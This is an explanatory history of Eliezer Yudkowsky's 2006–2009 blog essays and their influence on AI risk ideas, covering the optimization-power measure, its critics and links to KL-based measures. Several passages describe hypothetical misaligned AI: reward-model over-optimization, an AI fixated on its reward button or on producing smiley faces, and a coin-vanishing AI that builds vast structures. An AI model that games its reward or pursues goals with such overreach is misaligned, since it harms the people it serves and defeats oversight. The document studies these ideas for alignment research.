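# How Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2006–2009 blog essays shaped the concepts of AI risk

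## The blogs, their author and the ideas he inherited

Between 2006 and 2009 the American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published several hundred essays on two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Most of them teach how to reason well. A smaller group argues that a machine much more capable than people would not share human values by default, that a small error in its values could destroy almost everything people value, and that such a machine might improve itself very fast. Many readers know the essays as "the Sequences", after the linked series he arranged them into. People who work on the risks of advanced AI still use some of their terms and examples. To judge how much the field owes to the essays, and how much to older writers or to researchers who reached the same ideas independently, we first need to know what was already in print when Yudkowsky began.

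### Yudkowsky in 2006

When Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006, Yudkowsky was 27, self-taught, and a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). He had founded the small non-profit in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. "Singularity" is a loose term for the point at which machines smarter than people take over developing technology and the future becomes very hard to predict. SIAI studied what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, a superhuman machine whose design makes it act for people's good, and published his papers on the subject. In 2006 he also started a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, at Stanford University with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel.

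Until then, his readers were mostly on mailing lists. He ran one called SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), on superintelligent AI and threats to human survival; Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. He did not find the collaborators he wanted there. According to the community history on LessWrong, he tried to teach the list's members to use Bayes' theorem (the rule for how far evidence should shift a belief), failed, and went largely quiet to work on AI safety by himself. When that went more slowly than he had hoped, he began teaching the reasoning skills he thought the research required, to find and train other researchers. Yudkowsky has similarly said that after some years of failing to get others involved, he decided he had to go back and explain the basics first.

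### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), gave Yudkowsky the place to do it. LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* lists Hanson's "How To Join", of 20 November 2006, as the first post. Three days later a post on another blog, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), announced the new blog as part of FHI and reprinted Hanson's description. Hanson wrote that people tend to be overconfident, to think wishfully and to believe they have already corrected for both. Contributors would put a bit less effort into particular topics and a bit more into the general problem of being less biased. Other subjects were welcome to the extent that they illustrated a bias, but the description did not mention AI.

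An early snapshot of the blog in Rice's timeline lists 21 contributors, many of them philosophers and economists. They include Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI, and Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman, who both went on to write about AI risk. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts, according to Overcoming Bias' *About* page. The blog drew around a quarter of a million page views a month. Yudkowsky says on his website that he blogged daily from August 2007 to May 2009 because he suspected that a daily deadline would make him write faster. The deadline also led him to break long arguments into short posts, each linking back to the ones it relied on. He advises readers to read the posts in chronological order.

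By late 2008 both men wanted to slow down. In *Whither OB* (2008), posted on 17 November, Yudkowsky set out three options: recruit about seven people to write one post a week each, turn the blog into a community site where readers post and vote, or close it and keep the archive online. He leaned towards a mixture, with fewer posts on the old blog and a new site beside it. One reason was that the blog's most popular post had come from a reader, Kai Chang, but neither editor had time to vet everything readers might send in. He also wanted to start what he called an online rationalist community, whose members could find each other and meet. FHI and SIAI had both offered to pay for software if necessary.

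The domain name lesswrong.com dates from 10 December 2008, and the site ran on code from the link-sharing site Reddit. According to Rice's timeline, the test version launched on 26 February 2009 and ordinary users could post from 5 March. Yudkowsky moved his old posts there as initial content, and Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as a personal blog.

When LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky barred discussion of the singularity and of artificial general intelligence (AI with the general problem-solving ability of a person) until the end of April 2009. Posts on the old blog, Overcoming Bias, had focused on the singularity that winter at the expense of rationality. LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named* records the rule. The essays that matter most for AI risk therefore date from before the move. They first appeared on Overcoming Bias, though most later readers probably found them on LessWrong.

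### Why an argument about AI starts with bias and evolution

In 2007 the blog carried posts on wishful thinking, the meaning of evidence and how natural selection works. Yudkowsky meant much of this as preparation for writing about AI, and the best evidence is a post he delayed that autumn. He had scheduled it for after 31 October, to argue against people who think they have found one simple goal that would be safe to give a superintelligence, but it did not appear until 6 December. The day before, in *Fake Fake Utility Functions* (2007), he explained the delay: "It's incredible how one little issue can require so much prerequisite material." He opens the post itself, *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), by warning that it should be an anticlimax, since readers of the posts since 31 October ought to know virtually all the concepts already.

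One of those concepts is the utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Yudkowsky's example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) is somebody with a sick sister and some penicillin. Say that the outcome "she lives" gets a 1 and "she dies" a 0, and suppose that the drug raises her chance of living from 0.3 to 0.9. To score an action, multiply the number of each outcome by its probability given that action, and add up the products:

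expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the action × utility of the outcome)

Giving the penicillin scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it scores 0.3. An agent that always picks the action with the highest score is an expected utility maximizer. The definition allows any outcome to get a high number, so a function that rewards only the number of paperclips in the universe is as well formed as one that rewards a sister's recovery.

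The utility function assigns no value to the penicillin itself. The agent wants it only because it changes the probability that the sister lives, so its value is instrumental. The sister's life has terminal value because the agent wants it for its own sake. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the everyday example of a shopper who takes the car keys to open the car and drive to the supermarket for chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate, the shopper no longer has a reason to take the keys, open the car or make the drive. Yudkowsky compares the two kinds of value to integers and floating-point numbers in a programming language that never converts one into the other. Economists had worked with utility functions for generations before him, and the distinction between ends and means is at least as old as Aristotle.

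*Value is Fragile* (2009) shows most clearly how such pieces fit together. Yudkowsky said it relied on more of his Overcoming Bias writing than any other essay. Its thesis is that a future will hold almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in reliable detail. He declines three times to argue this in full, saying that it would take him back through 75% of his posts. He does list the background needed to answer one objection, which is that any successful mind would dislike repetition as people do, since boredom evolved because it was useful.

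Earlier posts had covered the background for each step of the reply. Natural selection has no foresight; it only keeps whatever drives happened to leave more descendants. Animals act on those drives directly, without working out what would maximize their offspring. Something that was useful only as a means to reproduction can therefore become an end in itself for the animal, as novelty did for humans. The last step, which comes from AI, is that an agent that does not know which of its options is best has to divide its effort between trying new ones (exploration) and repeating the best one found so far (exploitation). An expected utility maximizer can work out how much exploration is worthwhile, do that much, and then repeat the best option more or less forever, so it gets everything useful about boredom without being bored. Someone who lacks any one of these steps will probably find the objection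 convincing.

The essays on bias and probability matter to AI risk because they bear on whether readers can think about the subject at all. Yudkowsky later explained that people would keep choosing the more appealing charity over AI research until they understood scope insensitivity (concern for victims barely grows with their number), the affect heuristic (judging a risk by how it feels) and expected utility. His essay on treating fiction as evidence criticizes the habit of arguing about AI from films. He makes the link explicit in *Fake Utility Functions*, where he observes that people who meet the problem of programming a superintelligence try to solve it on the spot, and then quotes the psychologist Norman Maier's advice against proposing solutions too early. He had written about that advice a month or two before, in a post on group decisions.

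The 75% is a rough estimate that Yudkowsky made in retrospect, in a post where he says he has no time to explain himself. Some of the blog had other purposes. He wanted to write a book on rationality for the general public, and the pause on AI discussion at LessWrong would make little sense if he saw the rest only as groundwork. His December 2007 complaint is harder to discount because he wrote it while the schedule was slipping.

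### Twelve essays

These posts carry most of the argument about AI. All of them appeared first on Overcoming Bias.

- November 2007: *Thou Art Godshatter*, on how a process that selects only for reproduction left people with many separate desires.
- November 2007: *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, on ends, means and expected utility.
- November 2007: *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, on what goes wrong when a powerful device grants a wish as worded.
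- 6 December 2007: *Fake Utility Functions*, against single-principle goals for a superintelligence.
- June 2008: *Optimization and the Singularity*, on evolution and human thought as two kinds of search, and on minds that redesign themselves.
- June 2008: *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, on how small a part of the possible minds human minds make up.
- June 2008: *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, on why no argument would move every possible mind.
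- August 2008: *Magical Categories*, on why a set of examples may fail to teach a machine the concept its makers have in mind.
- October 2008: *Measuring Optimization Power*, which proposes a measure in bits.
- December 2008: *Recursive Self-Improvement*, on an AI that gets better at improving AI.
- December 2008: *Hard Takeoff*, on how fast that might go.
- 29 January 2009: *Value is Fragile*.

In 2015 MIRI published Yudkowsky's *Rationality*, an edited and rearranged selection of his essays. It contains nine of the twelve, with *Optimization and the Singularity* retitled *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, and leaves out *Measuring Optimization Power*, *Recursive Self-Improvement* and *Hard Takeoff*. The last two belong to a dispute with Hanson over the speed of AI progress, and both are in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

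### What was already in print

The idea that machines might improve themselves out of human reach was over forty years old when Yudkowsky wrote his essays. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Meeting that condition is the problem of Friendly AI, though Good did little work on it.

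Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the singularity a public topic with a 1983 magazine article and a 1993 essay. In the essay, he forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. Vinge emphasized unpredictability. He had noticed that a fiction writer could not tell a believable story about minds greater than his own.

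Bostrom shifted the question from when superintelligence would arrive to what goals it would have. In his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives and that a great deal would depend on the goals its builders gave it. The paper included the example of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, such as improving themselves, unless their makers counteract them. His paper came out after Yudkowsky's posts of autumn 2007 and before those of summer 2008, so the paper and the essays are better treated as contemporary works than as source and follower.

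Many of the ideas Yudkowsky drew on in the blog essays came from his own earlier writing. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes a design for a benevolent AI and discusses how an AI's psychology would probably differ from a human's. He later called it obsolete and referred readers to his later work and the blog. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. It already contains two examples he went on using for years: an AI that learns to produce smiles and ends up making smiley faces, and one that cares only about its own reward button.

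Yudkowsky also wrote two chapters of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. One covers cognitive biases that distort judgement about disasters, and the other covers AI as a danger and a possible help. The book came out in 2008, but both chapters were circulating in draft more than five months before Hanson's first post. In *Two draft papers*, a message to SL4 and several other lists on 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) defends the draft AI chapter against the researcher Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had proposed in 2001 building superintelligent machines to recognise human happiness from its outward expressions, and he objected to being the chapter's example of a mistake. The blog essays also pair bias with AI, on a larger scale.

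The essays therefore did not introduce the idea of machine self-improvement, the worry about control, or the warning that a plausible-sounding goal can go badly wrong. If the essays contributed something new, it must be narrower, such as a particular argument, definition or way of measuring, and must not appear in earlier papers by Yudkowsky or anyone else.

### Origin, relay and anticipation

An essay can be the origin, a relay or an anticipation of an idea that researchers use now. It is the *origin* if it states the idea first and later users took it from there, a *relay* if the idea is older but spread from the essay, and an *anticipation* if it states the idea first but later researchers reached it without drawing on the essay. For instance, the essays cannot be the origin of the intelligence explosion, because Good published the idea in 1965. Whether they relayed it depends on where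 later readers learned of it.

Dates can rule out an essay as the origin of an idea if it came too late, but they can't prove that it was the origin. Someone may still find an earlier statement, and a later idea need not have come from an earlier one. Showing that it did requires a citation, shared wording, a shared example or the later author's own testimony. Shared examples are stronger evidence than shared theses, because two people can easily think of a machine pursuing the wrong goal independently, but they are less likely to illustrate it with the same smiley faces.

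Even so, the smiley faces can be traced only to Yudkowsky, not to a particular text. He used them in 2004, before either blog existed, so someone who repeats them may have read the paper, a post or the book chapter. By these definitions, an essay that repeats one of his older ideas is at most a relay, even though the idea is his.

Establishing a relay requires an older text and some sign that later writers got the idea from the essay. They may cite the essay, remember it, or repeat a detail that the older text lacks. Anticipation is the hardest to establish, because it requires that there was no contact. The usual signs are a different technical literature, different words and an author who describes another path to the idea. Testimony can be unreliable, because people misremember where they read things and some have reason to exaggerate or downplay a connection with Yudkowsky. Personal contact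 also makes it harder to tell where an idea began. Bostrom, Sandberg and Shulman were on the blog's list of contributors almost from the start, and people who talk to each other can pass ideas in either direction before anyone writes them down.

Yudkowsky's blog posts can influence a work that does not cite them. Academic authors seldom cite blog posts, and they cite a respectable version of the same idea when one exists. Bostrom, for example, later quoted Yudkowsky on how unlike human minds an AI could be, but took the passage from the 2008 chapter. Other researchers learned the ideas from friends or from Bostrom's books, and may not know there was a post to cite. Showing that an author reached an idea independently requires either evidence that the author used a different source or the author's own account of how the idea came about.

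## Optimization power: intelligence as hitting a small target

The essays may have introduced a unit of measurement. In the autumn of 2008, Yudkowsky expected readers to ask what he meant by "intelligence", so he began with a simpler concept, optimization power, which is how strongly a process pushes events towards the outcomes it ranks highly. He expressed it in bits. *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008), published on 13 September, explains how to calculate it, and *Measuring Optimization Power*, published on 27 October, restates the method and adds ten remarks on how to use it.

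### The measure, step by step

The recipe has two ingredients. One is a preference ordering, which ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and allows ties. The other is a measure over the outcomes, a rule for how much of the whole space any set of outcomes takes up. If there are finitely many outcomes, the simplest measure just counts them. Now take the outcome that the process actually brought about, gather every outcome that ranks at least as high, and work out what share of the space they fill. That share is the size of the target. Optimization power is minus its base-2 logarithm:

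optimization power = −log2 (measure of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved / measure of all outcomes)

A panel of ten on-off switches has 2^10 = 1,024 possible settings. If four of them tie for best, choosing any of the four hits a target of 4/1,024, or 1/256, which is 8 bits. If only one setting were best, choosing it would score 10 bits. The worst setting scores 0, because every setting is at least as good as the worst. Each extra bit halves the target, so 20 bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million.

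The logarithm keeps large numbers manageable. If you shuffled the letters of a book at random, you would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. It also lets us add the bits from separate tasks. A process that hits a target covering a quarter of one space (2 bits) and another covering an eighth of an unrelated space (3 bits) has hit a thirty-second of the two combined (5 bits).

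The formula uses only the ranking. Moving from the second-best setting of the panel to the best adds one bit, whether the improvement is tiny or enormous. Ranks are not enough to judge a plan whose results are uncertain, so *Measuring Optimization Power* calls for a utility function and for the share of possible plans whose expected utility is at least as high as that plan's.

Yudkowsky compares the result to entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. If a switch decides whether the world survives and you don't know which way it is set, you can still force it to the right position. Under the second law of thermodynamics, doing so releases a bit of entropy somewhere else, perhaps as one photon of waste heat. Nobody cares about the photon, so disorder has gone down in the things people care about, even though total disorder has not. He argues that if people cared equally about every photon,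 they could never improve anything.

### One scale for evolution, chess programs and people

The formula has no term for thoughts, feelings or a brain. Yudkowsky applies it to a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10^29 atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms would be a vehicle, and most of those that would run would suit a driver less well than the Corolla does. Better cars are possible, but the designers still had to hit a tiny target. Audiences sometimes asked Yudkowsky whether he was repeating the creationist argument that atoms shaken in a box would never form a rabbit. He agreed that they wouldn't, but said creationists leave out natural selection, which keeps useful accidents and builds on them for billions of years.

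The definition therefore covers natural selection, a chess program and an engineer, although only the engineer thinks like a human. It makes sense to call something an optimizer when its goal is a better guide to the result than its inner workings are. Someone playing against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would struggle to predict its moves but could confidently predict that it would win. With billiard balls, by contrast, you normally have to follow the collisions to find out where the balls will stop.

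Defining intelligence as optimization power removes a dispute about words from arguments about AI risk. A machine that a critic calls merely mechanical, and so "not really intelligent", could still wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky concludes that the concept of a powerful optimization process is both necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. He is convincing that consciousness doesn't matter here, but it is more doubtful that measuring that power in bits is sufficient. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not come up heads on its next flip. The AI could vaporize the coin and then build a vast structure around the sun to power its checks that the coin was really gone. It would score no more than about one bit, because its goal divides the outcomes into two roughly equal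 halves. The measure leaves out an AI's effects on things it has no preferences about, and much of the danger lies in those effects.

### From power to intelligence

*Measuring Optimization Power* ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and Yudkowsky defended the phrase in a post the next day. "Efficient" means the process uses few resources for each bit of optimization. Natural selection produced the butterfly, which no engineer could build, but it took millions of species and an immense number of trials, so he calls it stupid. "Cross-domain" means the process can handle different kinds of problem. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, but if Kasparov had been free to win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table, and Deep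 Blue could not have anticipated or resisted that.

Hanson had objected in the comments on 27 October that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with a raw number of bits, and that the next post would deal with the difference. A later commenter illustrated Hanson's point with a village idiot who, given the password to an enormous forgotten bank account, would have far more optimization power than Einstein. In the comments on the September post, a reader called Nominull had complained that amputating a man's limbs would immediately make him less intelligent. Yudkowsky answered that it would make him less powerful, and that intelligence is how efficiently he uses the resources he has left, which also answers the bank account example.

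To measure efficiency, Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. Hanson thought this made little sense. He wanted something closer to an economist's production function, which describes how output changes as each input changes, and he expected it to be hard to decide which inputs count as intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that economists can leave the pricing to markets, whereas an AI has to value its own inputs and outputs, and may find a route to its goal that skips the priced steps. This explains why efficiency is hard to measure, but it doesn't justify dividing by resources. Suppose a phone runs a program with the ability of a seven-year-old, and a supercomputer with a thousand times the resources runs one with the ability of an eight-year-old. Dividing by resources would probably make the phone more intelligent, and few people use the word that way.

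Yudkowsky knew that every part of the definition had a precedent. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, posted on 29 October 2008, he quotes definitions collected by Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum had defined intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks beforehand like an immense search space. Kurzweil's definition stressed limited resources, including time. Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The image of a small target in a huge space therefore predates the essays, which add a way of saying how small the target is, relative to a stated ranking.

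Legg and Hutter also had a formula, published in 2006 and usually called universal intelligence. The clearest contemporary criticism of it came from Bill Hibbard, the researcher who had disputed Yudkowsky's draft chapter that same year. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, sets it out as follows. An agent acts in an environment, which returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent's value in that environment is its expected reward, averaged over time with fixed weights. Its intelligence is a weighted sum of those values over all computable environments:

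intelligence = sum over environments of (2^−K × the agent's value in that environment)

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment, so simple environments count most. Universal intelligence measures an agent's expected performance across all computable environments, while optimization power scores a single outcome in one space. Legg and Hutter's measure is therefore already cross-domain, but it doesn't count computing time against the agent. Yudkowsky's word "efficient" is meant to account for that.

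K depends on which universal computer runs the programs. Hibbard proved that, for any chosen environment, there is a machine on which the one-digit program "1" computes that environment, while the programs for all other environments begin with a long row of zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of one half, and the combined weight of the others can be made as small as desired, so an agent's measured intelligence depends almost entirely on how well it does in one environment. He also showed that if environments of the same size count equally and none ever returns to an earlier state, all agents get the same score, because an agent can then learn nothing about the future from the past. Legg and Hutter had cautioned that the choice of machine could affect the comparison between agents. Yudkowsky's measure has the same weakness in a more obvious form, since somebody has to choose the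 space of outcomes.

### What the bits leave out

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, looked for a rigorous version of the measure. In June he gave an example of how much the score depends on the set of possible outcomes, crediting the point to Tim Tyler, a frequent critic in the comments. An agent has to print a whole number and prefers smaller ones, so it prints 0. With a ten-digit printer there are 10^10 possible numbers, and the agent scores about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer it scores about 66 bits for printing the same 0, because the printer allows more numbers that are worse.

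Legg had made a related objection under the September post. He wrote that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave the example of finding the point closest to the origin, which gets no harder as the space grows. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader called Toby then compared two tasks that each require 10 million bits of output. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may be the same, which leaves two solutions and gives a score of 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output has to be an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Far more strings qualify for the second task, so its score is lower, but a few lines of code solve the first and nobody knew such a shortcut for the second.

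Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the short program at once. Someone who could only submit random strings to a checker would find it harder than the song. He distinguished how difficult a problem feels from the optimization power exerted in solving it and from the intelligence used. Deep Blue's programmers did their work once, but Deep Blue exerted optimization power in every game. Legg still objected that Yudkowsky had introduced the measure as a way "to quantify the power of a mind", yet a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get a massive score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense.

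Legg had the stronger argument in this exchange. Yudkowsky's distinctions are consistent, but they mean that a high score on one problem is weak evidence of what else the system can do. A commenter on Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gave an example. One program finds the number that must be added to x to make z, which is subtraction. Another finds values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true, a problem for which nobody knows a generally fast method. You can set up the two tasks so that a random guess has the same chance of success in each. The programs then score the same number of bits, although a pocket calculator can do the first task and a fast solver for the second would be an extraordinary achievement.

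There was a longer argument about resources. Tyler pointed out in 2008 that if you ignore time and the number of trials, the "best" algorithm is usually to try everything. When the point came up again under *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong answered that the formula scores the outcome a system actually achieves. If somebody will smash an AI in a year unless it delivers, it gets no credit for an exhaustive search that needs a century. His critic largely accepted this, but replied that ten minutes and ten years of searching would still produce different scores. Armstrong agreed that the score applies to a particular system, with its hardware and power supply, not to an abstract algorithm.

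Repeated trials raise a different difficulty. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a machine that always solves a puzzle with eight states, only one of which is best. Solving it once scores 3 bits. Solving it twice scores 6, because bits add up, even though the machine is no more powerful. The commenter proposed using the raw score to measure the optimization done on one occasion, and the expected score per occasion to measure the machine's power. The expected score also corrects for luck.

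Measuring optimization also requires a preference ordering, which an observer often has to guess. If a coin is flipped thirty times, a mind that wanted exactly the resulting sequence would have achieved 30 bits. Hanson objected in the first comment on the September post that, without some limit on which preferences are plausible, any behaviour can pass for optimization. Yudkowsky answered that a guess about preferences has to predict something in advance. He put this in terms of message length. It is worth treating something as a mind if stating what it wants and how powerful it is makes the whole description of later events shorter. For a coin that always lands heads, saying so is shorter than describing a mind that wants heads. It also helps that preferences tend to stay the same for longer than it takes to observe them, and that different people want many of the same things.

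This answer works well for things people can watch repeatedly, such as chess programs and other people, but less well for a single surprising event. *Measuring Optimization Power* treats highly optimized events as strong evidence of an optimizer, and a commenter objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. If you know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce something that good only once in 1,024 tries. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the outcome is with an optimizer compared with how likely it is without one, and the bits supply only part of that comparison.

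### Later definitions

Armstrong's June critique exposed two more gaps. He took eight equally likely outcomes with utilities from 0 to 7. The top outcome scores 3 bits, the second 2, and the one with utility 4 scores 1. One way to score a fifty-fifty gamble between the top outcome and the 1-bit outcome is to average their scores, which gives 2 bits, the same as getting the second-best outcome for certain. But if the top outcome's utility rises to ten trillion, the gamble becomes vastly better than the second-best outcome, while its average stays at 2 bits. Yudkowsky's suggestion of ranking plans by expected utility avoids this problem, but it requires a measure over all plans.

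The other gap is that "equally likely" has to mean equally likely if the system were not there, but the outcomes are states of a world that contains it. Some of these states include both the system and a result it would never allow. Someone therefore has to decide which world without the system corresponds to which world with it.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes that choice explicit. It starts from a set of possible actions, beliefs about the outcomes each action would lead to, a ranking or utility function, and a default distribution, which is what you would expect if nobody acted or if the agent took some standard action. Yudkowsky's formula is the first proposal it reviews. The paper is motivated by an analogy with information, which turned out to have one consistent scale, in bits, across very different settings. Optimization might have one too. However, the result depends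 heavily on the default. If a robot tidies a room that would otherwise have had one chance in 1,024 of being tidy, it has exerted 10 bits of optimization. The simplest measure would give only 1 bit, because it counts "tidy" and "untidy" as two equal possibilities.

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines optimization without using a default. It describes an optimizing system as a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from a broad range of starting points, even when something disturbs it on the way. Flint treats the optimizer and the thing it optimizes as one system, so a carpenter and a half-built table would count together. A marble in a bowl would also count, since it ends up at the bottom wherever you release it. Flint's definition is easier to apply to physical objects than Yudkowsky's because you can test it by nudging the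 system. But "small" needs a standard, and the obvious one, the size of the target relative to the whole space, is close to Yudkowsky's ratio.

The central idea in Flint's definition was already in the 2008 comments. Replying to Legg, Yudkowsky wrote that an optimizer steers events from many different starting points into one narrow set of results, which makes the result easier to understand than the path to it. Flint's post and the 2023 post both link to *Measuring Optimization Power*, as do dozens of other LessWrong posts up to December 2024, including some on learned optimizers. The essay is the origin of this line of work in the strict sense that later writers name it and start from its formula, often to replace it.

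### Bits of optimization and KL distance

Researchers who train language models also measure how hard they have optimized, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance, which is how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of each outcome's new probability divided by its old one. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used it to study the over-optimization of reward models, programs that learn to predict how people would rate an answer. As they pushed a language model towards answers that a reward model scored highly, quality by the standard that the reward model imitated first rose and then fell. They plotted quality against the square root of the KL distance from the original model.

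The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The standard formula for the KL distance is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. For 1,024 answers, the distance is about 8.6 bits.

The expected optimization power for the same procedure is about 10.8 bits. This is this report's own calculation from Yudkowsky's definition, with the original model's answers as the measure and the reward model's scores as the ranking. Ignoring ties, the share of answers at least as good as a random one is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers is the one with the smallest share. The negative natural logarithm of that smallest share averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 1,024, this is about 7.51 nats, or 10.8 bits.

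The gap is partly due to the two scales starting at different values. With a single random answer, the KL distance is zero because nothing has changed, but the expected optimization power is already 1.44 bits because a random answer usually beats some others. The two measures agree more closely if you keep only the best 1/256 of answers, in their old proportions. The KL distance is then exactly 8 bits, and so is the optimization power of the worst remaining answer.

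A change with no useful direction can have a large KL distance but no optimization power. A model that answers every question with the same nonsense has moved far by KL distance, but if the nonsense ranks last, its optimization power is 0. A proposal by Scott Garrabrant, which LessWrong writers discussed in August 2023, combines the two ideas. It uses the smallest KL shift that would have produced an expected result at least as good, so movement that doesn't improve the result isn't counted.

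A reader of the September 2008 post, signing as anon15, had already suggested using KL distance to compare search problems. This is probably a coincidence. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler published the quantity in 1951, and machine-learning researchers were already using it to keep models from drifting too far in training. Gao and his colleagues took the best-of-n formula from earlier OpenAI work on summarizing text. Their measure came from statistics and machine learning, so the essay at most anticipated the aim of measuring optimization in bits.

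## Minds that do not share human goals

Yudkowsky's formula for optimization power works with any ranking of outcomes, so people can't infer a process's goal from a high score. In the summer of 2008, before he published the formula, he wrote four essays on what a very capable machine might want. He argued that people can't find out by imagining what they would want in its place, and that they can't rely on an argument that any intelligent mind would have to accept.

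### Humans as a dot on the map

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, posted on 25 June, Yudkowsky calls "What will Artificial Intelligences be like?" a trick question. Humans form a natural class because they share one brain architecture, but "AI" covers nearly everything else, like a word for everything that isn't a duck. He describes a map of mind design space, the set of all possible ways to build a mind. All humans fit into a tiny dot, surrounded by "transhuman" minds, which may be much smarter than humans but are still recognizably people. Around those lie the minds that transhumans could grow into. The rest of the map is minds-in-general, including AIs stranger than any of these. The map is part of a still larger space of optimization processes, which also includes early natural selection.

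Yudkowsky draws humans as a dot because, he argues, members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much. He also points to ATP synthase, a molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals and plants, and suggests that two AI designs might be less alike than you and a petunia. Phil Goetz agreed in the comments that the space of possible minds is very large but rejected this argument for it. ATP synthase is a building block, and the same blocks can make very different things. *Hamlet* and a restaurant menu both contain the word "the", but that doesn't make them much alike. Goetz was right, and the point about sexual reproduction shows only that humans are alike, not how much AI designs would vary.

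The essay passed on an earlier idea with its map of possible minds. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) begins with a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman, "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". Yudkowsky (2002) had also already written about "minds-in-general" in a paper on general intelligence.

In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky (2008) explains why people misjudge minds unlike their own. Before 1966, some biologists believed that predators would limit their breeding to avoid running out of prey, because groups that did so would outlast groups that didn't. Michael Wade later created the conditions for such group selection in a laboratory by repeatedly selecting insect populations with few adults. The adults ate eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, instead of breeding less. Yudkowsky explains that people search for solutions that rank high by their own standards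 and never consider most of the others. The biologists were using this human search process to predict natural selection, which doesn't share human standards. He thinks people make the same mistake when they ask themselves what a sensible AI would do.

### Nobody inside to persuade

Yudkowsky had argued on 17 June, in *Ghosts in the Machine*, that "the program is the AI", with nothing separate from the code to examine its instructions and decide whether to follow them. One of the most common reactions to Friendly AI, he wrote, was that a machine able to change its own code would simply remove any constraints. He asked where that decision would come from, if not from the code. He retold a tutor's story about a student whose program for calculating a cookie recipe began with "Preheat oven to 350", because the student imagined someone inside the computer who would understand. Programmers don't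 have to foresee every decision for the code to determine it. Deep Blue played better chess than the people who wrote it, but each move still followed from their code.

A LessWrong post from 2015, *Are there really no ghosts in the machine?*, objects that people often defy their own programming. Evolution favoured survival and reproduction, yet some people want no children and some want to die. But a person who doesn't want children is still acting on desires that came from her genes and experience. The example better supports a different worry, that a process can build a mind whose goals differ from those the process favoured.

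*No Universally Compelling Arguments*, of 26 June, applies the same reasoning to persuasion. Yudkowsky imagines a mind in which a transistor outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind in which a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts, so that this mind rejects the argument. This breaks no law of physics, because the engineer put the little man there. Yudkowsky concludes that being compelling is a property of the minds that process an argument, not of the argument itself.

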